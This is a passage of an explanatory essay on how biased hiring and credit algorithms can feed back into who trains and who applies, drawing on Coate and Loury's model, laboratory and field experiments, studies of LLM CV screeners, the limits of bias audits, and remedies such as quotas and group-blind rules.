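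These results are the clearest evidence that identical people can become stuck at different levels of investment because of their group's history. But people can get stuck more easily in this game than in Coate and Loury's model. The firm sees no test result, so a worker can't improve her own chance of being hired by investing. She gains from investing only because the skill is worth more in the job than outside it, so a lower hiring rate always weakens her incentive. In Coate and Loury's model, a lower hiring rate weakens the incentive only if it narrows the gap between the true and false positive rates.

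Investing in these games also means choosing an option at a stated price, which is unlike studying for months. *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment* comes closer to real preparation. It describes a field experiment that paid students according to their rank on a mathematics exam, under rules that imitated competition for college places. The results suggest that students' incentive to prepare depended heavily on how strong their competitors were, and that preferential treatment could increase preparation overall. A student with little chance of winning under the ordinary rules may start to study when a prize comes within reach, while one who would have won anyway may study less.

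### Unequal treatment with equal incentives

Yang's August 2025 experiment with 553 people seems to contradict the models. Participants whom a hiring algorithm underrated invested 17.7% more than the others.

The acceptance rates show why this result doesn't test the models' main prediction:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
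| Underrated group | 70% | 0% | 70 points |

In Yang's experiment, the return to investing was the same for both groups for a given reward. Coate and Loury's model therefore predicts that they would invest equally, as it does for Craig and Fryer's test. In the three-result example, by contrast, the strict rule cuts the difference from 80 points to 40. Yang's experiment shows how people react to unfair treatment when their incentives are the same, but not what they do when unfair treatment also makes investing less worthwhile.

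Within those limits, the result is still surprising. A qualified person in the underrated group faced a 30% chance of rejection, while one in the favoured group faced none. One might expect cautious people to invest less when the investment could be wasted. Perhaps some participants wanted to prove the algorithm wrong, or focused more on the certainty of rejection without the qualification than on how much the qualification improved their chances.

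The effect was not statistically significant in the first round alone. It may take experience to develop, or one round may be too little data to detect it. This matters outside the laboratory because most people decide only once or twice in their lives whether to take a degree or learn a trade. They hear about other people's rejections but rarely get to make the same choice again after their own.

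If the effect carried over to the strict rule in the three-result example, so that 17.7% more people trained than the return to investing justifies, the share of the group that trains would rise from 26% to about 31%. Employers would still reject the unclear cases, and the group would stay in the trap. Investment would have to be 92% above the predicted level for the group to reach 50%. But if the strict rule already led 45% of a group to train, a 17.7% increase would bring the share to 53%, and employers would find it profitable to relax their rule.

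### People who see their own score

A score can also change what people do after the decision. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) give the example of a manager who hires an applicant despite an algorithm's prediction that he will perform poorly, then tells the applicant about the prediction. Bauer and Gill wanted to know whether hearing about it would make him work less hard.

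Bauer and Gill ran an experiment with five treatments, real payments and badly wrong scores. Participants who learned their score, and learned that someone had been able to use it in a decision about them, shifted their behaviour towards it. This made the score more accurate than it would otherwise have been. Bauer and Gill also asked participants what they thought others expected of them, because people often feel uncomfortable about falling short of such expectations.

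The results fit two explanations. The score may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people don't adjust far enough, so that a low prediction makes a low standard seem normal. It may also give employees an excuse, since someone who knows that the manager saw a poor prediction and hired him anyway can tell himself that the manager is content with poor work.

When the decision-maker had overruled the score, this happened only if the score came from an algorithm. Participants apparently inferred different motives for overruling an algorithm than for overruling a human expert. This complicates the case for human review, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong prediction may not stop it from influencing the person it concerns.

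The effect differs from the one in Yang's experiment, where the underrated people tried harder. The two settings are not directly comparable, because Yang's participants could respond to a biased rule by investing before it was applied to them, while Bauer and Gill's learned about an individual score after the decision that used it. This timing may explain the difference, since people who already have the job can't improve their chances of getting it by resisting a low expectation. That is only a guess, as neither experiment varied the timing.

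If an anchoring effect carries over to real jobs, employers would find it hard to detect. Any drop in effort among the people a firm hires would enter the performance records used for retraining. Those records would seem to confirm the original score, even though the applicants had been as well qualified as anyone else.

### Qualified people who stay away

A person who expects unfair treatment may keep her skills but apply elsewhere. Her group's qualification rate doesn't change, but the rate among its applicants rises or falls depending on who stays away. Suppose 52% of a group is qualified. If half of the qualified members don't apply, 35% of the applicants are qualified. If half of the unqualified members don't apply instead, 68% are. In the three-result example, an employer that estimated the group's rate from its applicants would reject the unclear cases if the estimate were 35% and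 hire them if it were 68%.

The strict rule could discourage either qualified or unqualified people from applying. An unqualified person has no chance of the job under this rule, so even a small application fee should put her off, while a qualified person still has a 40% chance. That would improve the pool and counteract the bias. But qualified people often have better alternatives, and may be the first to decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

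In *(Mis)anticipated discrimination*, O'Leary (2025) designed an experiment around that second possibility. Each participant belongs to a green or a purple group and draws a new productivity value in each of twelve rounds. She can take that value as payment or apply for one of three jobs that pay 90 tokens. Unsuccessful applicants get nothing, so more productive participants give up more by applying. A robot receives each applicant's colour and a noisy measure of her productivity, and hires the applicants with the highest expected productivity.

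This game has an equilibrium with equal treatment, in which people of both colours apply if their value is at most 38.5. It also has an unequal one, in which green people apply only if their value is at most 1, and purple people if it is at most 58. These cut-offs maximize a person's expected payment if her chance of getting a job at the cut-off is about 43% in the equal equilibrium, and 1% for green people and 64% for purple people in the unequal one. In the unequal equilibrium, the robot's lower expectations of green applicants are accurate because the more productive green people have not applied, even though nobody has become less skilled.

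O'Leary starts the robot with an estimate that lies between the two equilibria, with cut-offs of 19.75 for green applicants and 51.5 for purple ones. Participants' choices can then move the market towards equal treatment or away from it, so the experiment directly tests whether a biased estimate grows or fades when people respond by withdrawing. O'Leary planned eight groups of up to 16 people in each of three treatments, for a total of up to 384 participants.

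The experiment also tests whether people misunderstand why they face discrimination. Participants know that the employer uses one of two robots. Robot A is prejudiced. It subtracts 90 points from every green applicant's measure and adds 10 to every purple applicant's. Robot B has no prejudice and learns from the data who is likely to be applying. All sessions actually use robot B, and participants guess each round which robot they face.

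The difference should affect whether green people apply. If more productive green people start applying, robot B can learn to expect more of green applicants, but robot A will keep subtracting 90 points. Someone who wrongly believes she faces robot A will therefore underestimate what her group could gain by applying. O'Leary reports from a representative American survey that people overestimate how much discrimination is due to prejudice, and expects the same mistake to help sustain the unequal equilibrium in the laboratory. One treatment tells participants the highest productivity among each group's applicants, which should help them see what is happening. O'Leary wrote the plan three days before the sessions began on 17 November 2025, so its claims about the experiment are predictions.

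Field evidence suggests that an algorithm can also encourage applications. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, where most workers are men. The gap between women's and men's application completion rates was smaller when applicants expected an AI system, rather than a person, to assess them. Survey answers suggested that one reason was that women expected less bias from the AI.

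Applicants respond to the bias they expect, which may be quite different from the actual bias. A biased algorithm with a reputation for fairness would not deter anyone from applying, so its errors would not be amplified in this way, though they could still persist through selective labels. A fair algorithm that people distrust could lose good applicants, and its later data could then seem to justify the distrust. Some people are averse to algorithms in general, so the same tool may attract applicants from one group and put off those from another.

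### When the reward goes to the CV

Pagan and colleagues' classification separates investment from gaming, which improves only the signal, but the two compete for an applicant's time and money. If a better-worded CV raises her chances as much as a year of training, she has reason to choose the CV because it takes less of both.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that wording alone can improve a CV's chances with an AI screener. They took 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI became common and had several language models rewrite each one. When the same models then screened the CVs, most strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even when Xu and colleagues controlled for content quality. Preferences between one model's version and another's were less consistent. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are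 no longer current.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their CVs with the same model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The study doesn't show what real employers would have done with the shortlists, or whether applicants know which model an employer uses.

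Rewarding style can weaken the incentive to train even if everyone can use the same tools. Suppose a screener that judges only content accepts 60% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, a difference of 40 percentage points. If it decides half of its cases on style, and style is unrelated to qualification, the difference falls to 20 points, which halves the return to investing. In effect the signal is noisier, as in Lundberg and Startz's model, and the employer may not notice because the CVs look better than before.

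Unequal access to the right model adds a bias between groups. Suppose the CV screen only decides who goes on to a proper test. If using the right model raises a person's chance of reaching the test by 40%, it also raises her return to training by 40%, as long as the later test stays the same. A group whose members use the model less would therefore have less reason to train. The difference in writing tools would lead to a difference in skills, even though the screener never used group membership.

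This bias is easier to reduce than most. Telling the screening model to ignore who or what wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing, reduced its preference for its own CVs over human ones by 17% to 63%. Xu and colleagues also warn that the favoured style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring. This would be a feedback loop in the signal, which could continue without any change in the number of qualified people.

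### What this implies for the feedback gain

The formula for the gain in Coate and Loury's model includes only people's response to incentives. The experiments suggest adding a term for how they react to the judgement itself:

gain = response to the changed return to investing + direct response to being underrated or overrated

The incentive term is positive if a lower estimate reduces the return to investing. The purple workers in Dianat and colleagues' study behaved as this predicts. So did the workers in Feltovich and colleagues' study who invested less when a policy made the job secure, although in that case leniency weakened the incentive. The direct term is negative if underrated people try harder, as in Yang's experiment, and positive if they move towards a low score, as in Bauer and Gill's.

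Even a small direct term can change the outcome noticeably. Suppose the incentive term is 0.65, as in the earlier example with a continuous score. On its own, it turns a permanent 2-point error into an estimated gap of 5.7 points. Adding a direct term of −0.1 would reduce the gap to 4.4 points, and adding one of +0.1 would increase it to 8 points.

To calculate the direct term from Yang's 17.7%, we would need to know how large an error in the estimate would produce the 30-point difference in acceptance rates. If half of the favoured group invested, 17.7% more would be about 9 points. If the estimates for the two groups differed by 10 points, the direct term would be about −0.9, and adding the incentive term of 0.65 would leave the total gain negative. If they differed by 50 points, the direct term would be only about −0.18.

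The supermarket study has a similar problem of units, because it measures managers' bias in standard deviations of a reaction-time test. Its effects suggest a positive gain when an employer retrains on performance, but they concern effort after hiring. Effort lost under one manager could also return as soon as the worker got a different one, whereas a person who never trained would still lack the skill.

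A positive gain is therefore the most likely result where a biased screener reduces the benefit of qualifications, but the evidence doesn't establish that the gain is close to the 0.9 needed to turn a 2-point error into a 20-point one. Over-investment would slow the growth of an error or reverse it in some groups, but Dianat and colleagues found that groups can still remain stuck once a shared history has set everyone's expectations. To measure the gain, an experiment would have to shift a screener's estimate by a few points for randomly chosen cohorts and let them learn the resulting acceptance rates before they decided whether to train. It would then have to test everyone in those cohorts, including people the screener rejected.

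## What an audit of outputs can and cannot show

Following cohorts takes years and is expensive, so employers and regulators usually audit a screening system's outputs instead. They check the scores or decisions it produces on real or invented cases at one point in time. An output audit can catch serious unfairness, but it takes the applicants' qualifications as given.

### Four audits of one employer

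Auditors mostly compare groups on one of these measures:

- Selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the system accepts. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.
- Error rates, meaning the true and false positive rates in each group. The auditor has to know who was qualified.
- Calibration, meaning whether the estimates are right on average. If a model gives some people a 76% chance of being qualified, about 76% of them should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.
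- Replies to matched CVs, which are pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name.

Suppose an auditor visits the employer in the three-result example after the two groups have settled at 52% and 26%. The employer hires people with unclear results if they belong to the first group and rejects them if they belong to the second.

| Measure | First group | Second group | Result |
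|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 61.6% | 10.4% | Ratio of 0.17, far below 0.8 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 40% | Unequal |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% | Unequal |
| Unclear cases who are qualified: estimate and truth | 76% and 76% | 51% and 51% | Calibrated |
| Matched CVs with an unclear result | Accepted | Rejected | Unequal |

The employer fails the ratio test badly but passes the calibration test, because its estimates are exactly right. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong.

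The error rates also contain information about people's incentive to train. Training raises a person's chance of getting the job by 80 percentage points in the first group and by 40 in the second. Comparing only true positive rates can mislead. In Yang's experiment, those rates differed even though both groups had the same incentive.

The employer's estimates can look perfectly calibrated even when they are wrong. Suppose its estimate of 26% for the second group were self-confirming and the true rate were 52%. Its records would still contain no mistakes, and nobody could check its estimate for the unclear cases, because it would never have hired any of those applicants.

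All these tests compare groups, so they also miss harm that the groups share. If both groups were at 26%, their selection rates, error rates and replies to matched CVs would be identical, and the estimates would be calibrated. Everyone, including the employer, would still be worse off than if both groups were at 52%.

In Coate and Loury's model, fair treatment means applying the same standard to both groups. Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, points out that a regulator can observe acceptance rates but not the standard. Software makes fair treatment easier to check, because the regulator can inspect a program's estimates, which it can't do with a manager's beliefs.

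### Pooled and missing data

The result of a selection-rate audit also depends on which applications the auditor counts together. In data from the vendor pymetrics, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact. Pooling the positions hid this because a high ratio in one job can offset a low ratio in another.

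Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the missing data can decide an audit's result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is exactly 0.8. If the employer also rejected 20 people who didn't state their sex, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67, if all 20 were women, to 0.96, if all 20 were men. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race.

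### What matched CVs measure

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known matched-CV experiment. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. A better CV also raised callbacks more for white-sounding names. This second result is more relevant to feedback, because a person's incentive to improve her qualifications depends on how much doing so would change employers' replies.

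The gap an auditor finds depends on which CVs she sends. In the three-result example, she would find no difference between the groups if all her invented applicants passed the test. If they all had unclear results, every pair would get different answers. The share of pairs with different answers would be 30% if the mix of results resembled the second group's and 41% if it resembled the first group's.

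*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, May 2026) tested 29 language models on 177 occupations. The researchers invented candidates from US labour-market data and wrote each CV in eight versions, stating every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. This let the researchers separate the weight a model put on qualifications from the weight it put on group membership.

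Among the 20 models that developers had trained to follow instructions, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men. This means that a model choosing between two equal candidates picks the woman about 53 times in 100. Black candidates had an 8% advantage over white ones, and disabled candidates had a 6% disadvantage. Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models before and after instruction training, the last stage of training. They found that it raised the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage of disabled candidates.

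The models also gave all three groups more credit than others for the same general skills, but penalized them more for having no work experience on their CVs. If employers followed such models, members of these groups would have a stronger incentive to learn skills they can list on a CV, and a harder time getting a first job. The average advantage or disadvantage doesn't reveal either effect.

Wang and colleagues had no data on how the invented candidates would have performed, so they could not distinguish statistical discrimination based on accurate inferences about the groups from error. The experiment also does not show how employers use such recommendations or whether applicants know about them. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

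### Two worlds with identical data

Even an auditor with perfect data on the three-result employer could not tell why only 26% of the second group trains, because two explanations fit everything she could observe.

In world A, training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, as in the original example. The second group trains less because it faces the strict rule.

In world B, the first group is the same as before, but 26% of the second group has training costs below 0.26 and the rest have costs above 0.52. The return to training is 0.26 under the strict rule and 0.52 under the lenient one, so 26% of the second group trains under either rule.

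| If the employer hires the second group's unclear cases | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the next cohort that trains | 52% | 26% |
| Share of the next cohort that gets the job | 61.6% | 40.8% |
| Employer's profit per applicant from the next cohort | 0.232 | −0.184 |

While the strict rule is in force, both worlds produce the same data. The auditor can look at the employer's estimates and rule, the test results, and whether people turn out to be qualified. Training costs affect these only through the share of the group that trains, which is 26% in both worlds. Every selection rate, error rate and calibration figure is therefore the same in both, as are the replies to matched CVs. A larger sample wouldn't help the auditor tell the two worlds apart, and neither would learning which rejected people were qualified, because that would only confirm the 26%.

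The worlds differ in what people would do under a rule they don't currently face. Old records could show which world the second group lives in if that group had once faced the lenient rule. If about 52% of its members trained at that time and costs haven't changed since, the group lives in world A.

The second group in World B isn't necessarily less able or less willing to learn. Its training costs may be high because its members have worse schools or less money, and these disadvantages may come from discrimination elsewhere. But the employer's rule would not be keeping the group's qualification rate down.

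### Direct and systemic discrimination

Economists have recently developed terms for this distinction. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) defines direct discrimination as treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees is the same. Matched-CV studies measure this. Systemic discrimination is a difference in treatment that arises because discrimination in other decisions has changed people's qualifications or the evidence of them. Total discrimination includes both. Onuchic calls direct discrimination "ex-post" and total discrimination "ex-ante".

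Bohren and colleagues illustrate the difference with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. The company applied the rule to Black and white workers alike, so there was no direct discrimination. But fewer Black workers had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in schools, and a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. The Court ruled against the company.

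In the three-result example, the selection rates differ by 51.2 points. If the employer applied the first group's rule to the second and nobody changed their behaviour, it would accept 40.8% of the second group instead of 10.4%. Direct discrimination therefore accounts for 30.4 points, and the remaining 20.8 come from the difference in training. (Applying the second group's rule to the first gives a different split, 40.8 and 10.4, because the effect of the rule depends on how many people are qualified.)

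Whether the 20.8 points count as systemic discrimination depends on whom the researcher treats as equally qualified to begin with. Suppose the researcher compares people with the same training costs. In world A, a person with a cost of 0.4 gets training if she belongs to the first group but not if she belongs to the second, so all 20.8 points are systemic. In world B, people with the same costs make the same choice regardless of group, so none of the points are systemic. If the researcher instead compares the groups as a whole, the 20.8 points count as systemic in both worlds. Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers should state openly which comparison they use.

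They show how much it matters with an invented example about cancer screening, in which three economists study the same doctors:

- One gives the doctors identical files for Black and white patients, and finds that white patients are slightly less likely to get a recommendation for screening.
- Another gives patients identical histories to tell the nurse who writes the file. White patients are now slightly more likely to get a recommendation, because nurses describe their histories in more serious terms.
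- The last tests randomly chosen patients for cancer, whatever the doctor recommended. Among patients with the same cancer status, white patients are much more likely to get a recommendation, because Black patients tend to know less about cancer in their families.

All three results are correct, and a matched-CV audit corresponds to the first.

### How much a standard audit misses

Direct discrimination at one stage can affect the evidence applicants have at the next. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in a later version of *Systemic Discrimination*, measured this with an "iterated audit." They sent invented applications to American automotive firms, the industry where Kline, Rose and Walters had found the most direct discrimination in their experiment. Among applicants with no work experience, those with white-sounding names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback, but the gap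 was only 4 points among applicants with experience.

However, experience raised the chance of a callback by 10 percentage points, and Black applicants would have had more trouble getting experience. To estimate how much more, Bohren and colleagues counted local job openings and asked hiring managers how often a callback leads to a job. They concluded that about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic, and that an ordinary matched-CV audit of that round would have missed that half.

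In another experiment, the standard method missed nearly all of the effect of gender. A language model wrote recommendation letters for identical CVs with male or female names, and it worded the letters differently. Hiring managers then rated the applications. When men and women had the same letters, the differences in their ratings were small and not statistically significant. When each had the letter written for their own sex, managers were substantially more likely to hire the men and offered them 21% higher pay.

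The applicants in these experiments are fictitious, so they can't decide to train less. An experiment in the earlier version comes closer to Coate and Loury's mechanism. Participants chose how hard to work for two companies, one of which paid members of one group less for the same effort. Those who expected the lower pay made less effort, so they also earned less from the other company, which paid both groups by the same rule. A test for direct discrimination at that company would find none, and its pay gap would look like a difference in diligence.

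### Do output audits mismeasure harm?

One argument for this has four premises:

1. An output audit describes how a system treats people as they are when the auditor looks.
2. The system also affects who trains, who applies and what later records contain.
3. These effects are part of the harm or benefit that the system causes.
4. Systems with identical audit results can differ in these effects.

If all four premises are true, audit results alone aren't enough to determine how much harm a system does. Worlds A and B prove the last one within Coate and Loury's model, but people can reasonably dispute how much the argument matters in practice.

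Audits are worth continuing because they can reveal a problem, even though they don't measure its size or find its cause. A ratio of 0.17 is easy to notice, and if a biased system discourages one group from training, that group's selection rate will usually fall further. But the ratio can also improve without any more people being hired. Under the strict rule, unqualified members of the second group are never hired, so if half of them stop applying, the group's selection rate rises from 10.4% to 16.5%, and the ratio from 0.17 to 0.27.

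A more serious objection is that feedback may be weak. With a gain of 0.2, a permanent error of 2 points ends as an estimated gap of 2.5, so an auditor who measured the error at launch would be nearly right about its final effect. With a gain of 0.9, the same error ends as an estimated gap of 20, and she would be badly wrong. The importance of the argument therefore depends on the gain, which nobody has measured well.

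Audits can overstate harm as well as understate it. An auditor who blamed the employer for the whole 51.2-point gap would be right in world A but overstate the employer's share by 20.8 points in world B. An audit at launch also overstates the final gap when feedback is negative. The argument therefore supports the claim that output audits mismeasure harm, but not that they generally understate it.

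Employers might also object to the third premise by arguing that they aren't responsible for how people respond. This seems a good defence for one small firm, which can't change how many people train. It is weaker for a vendor that screens for many employers, and it gives a regulator no reason to leave the combined effect out of its assessment.

US law holds employers responsible for only some of the effects of earlier discrimination. *Griggs* held a company liable for a rule that turned discrimination in schools into a disadvantage at work, but only because the rule was unrelated to the job. Bohren and colleagues note that the legal concept of disparate impact fits a comparison of people who are equally productive now. On that view, an employer may be liable for rejecting qualified people, but not for how many people became qualified.

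### How to measure the loop itself

To measure feedback, someone has to change the rule, or the reward for training, and observe how people respond. Several designs could do this. The periods below are rough estimates for a job that takes a year's training, as in the example.

| Design | Data needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the system in some places before others, in random order | Training records for everyone in a cohort, in places with and without the system | At least two years, so that people can hear about the rule and train |
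| Accept some rejected people at random | Their performance in the job | Six months to a year |
| Follow people who might apply | A list of people drawn up before they apply, linked to records of training and applications | Two or more rounds of hiring |
| Change the return to training at random | Training costs or rewards that differ by chance, and records of who trains | About a year |

A staggered launch comes closest to measuring the feedback gain. If the system's estimate of a group is 10 points lower in some towns, and the share of people who train there falls by 5 points, the gain is 0.5. An experiment needs about 1,300 people in each arm to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant fall from 31% to 26%. If the estimates differed by only 2 points, the same gain would produce a 1-point difference, and the experiment would need about 30,000 people in each arm.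 Assigning whole towns rather than individuals would raise both numbers. Small biases are therefore the hardest to study, even if they do the most damage in the long run.

Random acceptance is faster, but it tests only whether the employer's current estimate is right. Suppose an employer thinks about half of a group's unclear cases are qualified, and it hires 50 of them at random. About 26 will be qualified if the estimate is right, and about 38 if 52% of the group is actually trained. A result above 32 would point to the 52% figure, with about a 3% risk of error either way. If the employer was right all along, the trial costs it as much as 47 good hires would earn it. The trial also can't show how many people would train under a more lenient rule.

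Following possible applicants would show whether a group's qualified members have stopped training or stopped applying. The employer's own records can't show this because they begin with an application. A researcher could start with a list of school-leavers and link it to training records and job applications, much as Bakker and colleagues linked credit files to Census data. The researcher would need permission to combine records from several organizations, and could not identify the cause of a change unless the rule also varied between people for some unrelated reason.

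The cheapest way to tell world A from world B is to offer randomly chosen members of the second group a grant of 0.26 towards the cost of training. A researcher could do this without involving the employer. Under the strict rule, people who receive the grant will train if their costs are 0.52 or less, which is 52% of them in world A but still 26% in world B. About 50 people with the grant and 50 without would be enough to detect a difference that large.

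A grant changes the price of training but not how people feel about an unfair screener, so researchers can't use it to measure the direct reaction that Yang's experiment suggests. To measure that too, they would have to vary the standard itself.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is one of the first laws in the United States on automated hiring tools. It requires employers that rely heavily on such a tool to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must calculate each group's selection rate, or the share of the group that scores above the median, and divide it by the highest group's rate. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, where Wang and colleagues found a penalty. It also sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the three-result example could publish a ratio of 0.17 and keep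 using its test without breaking this law.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Yearly audits could at least show whether a group's selection rate was falling, but some employers and auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and the city kept no public archive.

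Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the state comptroller's December 2025 review. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department has since gained money, staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. Better enforcement would produce more audits of the same kind, which include no data on training or on people who didn't apply.

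Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback in high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. If such a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This wording clearly fits a model that learns from its own past decisions, but it fits less well when people respond to biased outputs by getting less training themselves, since the new data are then accurate. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that stays fixed in use until the firm replaces it with a retrained version. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

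US federal regulators have been moving away from disparate impact, the legal basis for challenging a rule that harms a group without mentioning it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing this test from its rules on equal access to credit. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo on employment argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts the Civil Rights Act. Without the test, a lender whose model does not use race has less legal reason to compare approval rates between groups.

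## Remedies and how they can fail

In the three-result example, a remedy has a lasting effect only if it gets at least half of the second group to train, which takes the group past its tipping point. Employers will then hire its applicants with unclear results without pressure, and the remedy can end. A self-confirming belief is easier to remedy, because employers only need enough evidence to correct it.

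### Quotas

Coate and Loury asked whether affirmative action has to be permanent. They modeled it as a quota that requires employers to accept the same share of each group but lets them choose how.

Suppose the second group makes up 1% of applicants. Employers accept 61.6% of the first group, so they must now accept 61.6% of the second. Only 40.8% of the second group pass or get an unclear result, so employers also have to hire about 35% of those who fail. They could instead turn away some of the first group's unclear cases, but they would lose more that way because that group is so much larger. An unqualified member of the second group now has a 48% chance of getting the job, and training raises it to 100%. The gain of 52 percentage points leads 34% of the next cohort to train, up from 26%.

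As more of the group trains, fewer of its members fail, and employers can meet the quota by hiring fewer people who failed. This strengthens the incentive to train, but the training rate stops rising at 48%, where employers still hire about 8% of the people who fail. Close to 52%, for each point that one cohort falls short, employers hire enough failing applicants that the next cohort falls 1.08 points short, so the quota can't close the last part of the gap. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronizing. Employers correctly believe that the second group is less qualified, and the easier standard they use to meet the quota keeps it less qualified. If the quota ends, the group returns to 26%, because 48% is below the tipping point.

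Small changes to the example give very different results:

| Version of the example | Tipping point | Second group's rate before the quota | Under the quota | After it ends | Second group's share of applicants must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 26% | 48% | 26% | 1.9% |
| Reward of 0.6, and a bad hire costs twice what a good one earns | 40% | 24% | 48% | 48% | 9.3% |
| Reward of 0.9 | 50% | 36% | 28% | 36% | 15.3% |

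In the second version, the group passes the tipping point with the fourth cohort, and employers could then drop the quota without any loss to the group. In the third version, the quota leaves the group less qualified than before.

Coate and Loury give a sufficient condition for a quota to end the stereotype. The condition is that raising the standard always lowers the share of a group that gets the job, even counting the extra people who train because of the higher standard. Two groups with equal acceptance rates must then face the same standard, so they have the same incentive to train and do so at the same rate. If training costs are evenly spread, the condition holds whenever the return to training never exceeds the average cost. The average cost is 0.5 in all three versions, and the highest returns are 0.52, 0.48 and 0.72, so only the second version meets the condition.

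The condition also holds if costs are evenly spread and the worst test result is less than twice as common among unqualified people as among qualified ones. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that a quota will end the stereotype if test results are a weak guide to who has trained, or if the average person would find training a poor investment even with the strongest incentive. They also prove that patronizing equilibria can exist with continuous scores, so the result does not depend on a test with three outcomes. However, Kidd, Carlin and Pot's laboratory experiment did not fully reproduce the result.

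In the original example, once the second group makes up more than about 2% of applicants, employers lose less if they meet the quota by rejecting unclear cases from the first group. That group then trains less, and both groups end up at 26%. Coate and Loury acknowledge in a footnote that a quota can remove a stereotype by lowering employers' opinion of the favoured group.

A modest quota can also widen a skills gap that stereotypes did not cause. Suppose training is harder for one group, perhaps because its schools are worse, and employers use a lax standard for both groups. To narrow the gap in hiring, employers lower the standard for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the other. Because both standards are lax, this weakens the disadvantaged group's incentive to train and strengthens the other's, so the gap in qualification rates grows even as the hiring gap shrinks.

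### One standard for both groups

Regulators could instead require employers to treat applicants with the same test result in the same way. An employer that can't consider group membership will judge unclear cases by the qualification rate of all applicants. If the groups in the three-result example are equal in size, the pooled rate is 39%. The employer rejects everyone with an unclear result, and the first group's qualification rate falls to 26% as well. If the second group makes up 5% of applicants, the pooled rate is 50.7%. The employer hires the unclear cases from both groups, and the second group's qualification rate recovers to 52%.

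The outcome depends on whether the share is above or below about 7.7%. Either outcome will last after the rule ends, because employers have no reason to distinguish between groups with the same qualification rate. A group-blind rule therefore reliably ends unequal treatment, but it can do so by moving everyone to the worse equilibrium.

Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything that employers see. They compare the regulator to an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions.

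Removing group membership from a model's data does not solve the problem, because other characteristics can stand in for it. Suppose 98% of the unclear cases from one postcode belong to the first group, and 2% of those from another do. A model that is given the postcode but not the group will estimate that 76% of the first postcode's unclear cases are qualified and 52% of the second's. An employer that requires an estimate of at least 75% will hire only from the first postcode, which is almost the same as hiring only from the first group.

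Zhu proposes a rule called "common identity", which uses group membership to prevent this:

1. The model makes two predictions for each applicant, one as if she belonged to the first group and one as if she belonged to the second.
2. The employer averages the two predictions, using the same weights for every applicant.
3. It accepts everyone whose average reaches a cut-off, which it can choose freely.

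With equal weights, every unclear case in the example gets a score of 64%, whatever the person's group or postcode. The weights must be the same for everyone, or the postcode can affect the score. This happens in a model without group data, which also averages the two predictions but gives more weight to whichever group is more common among people with the applicant's characteristics.

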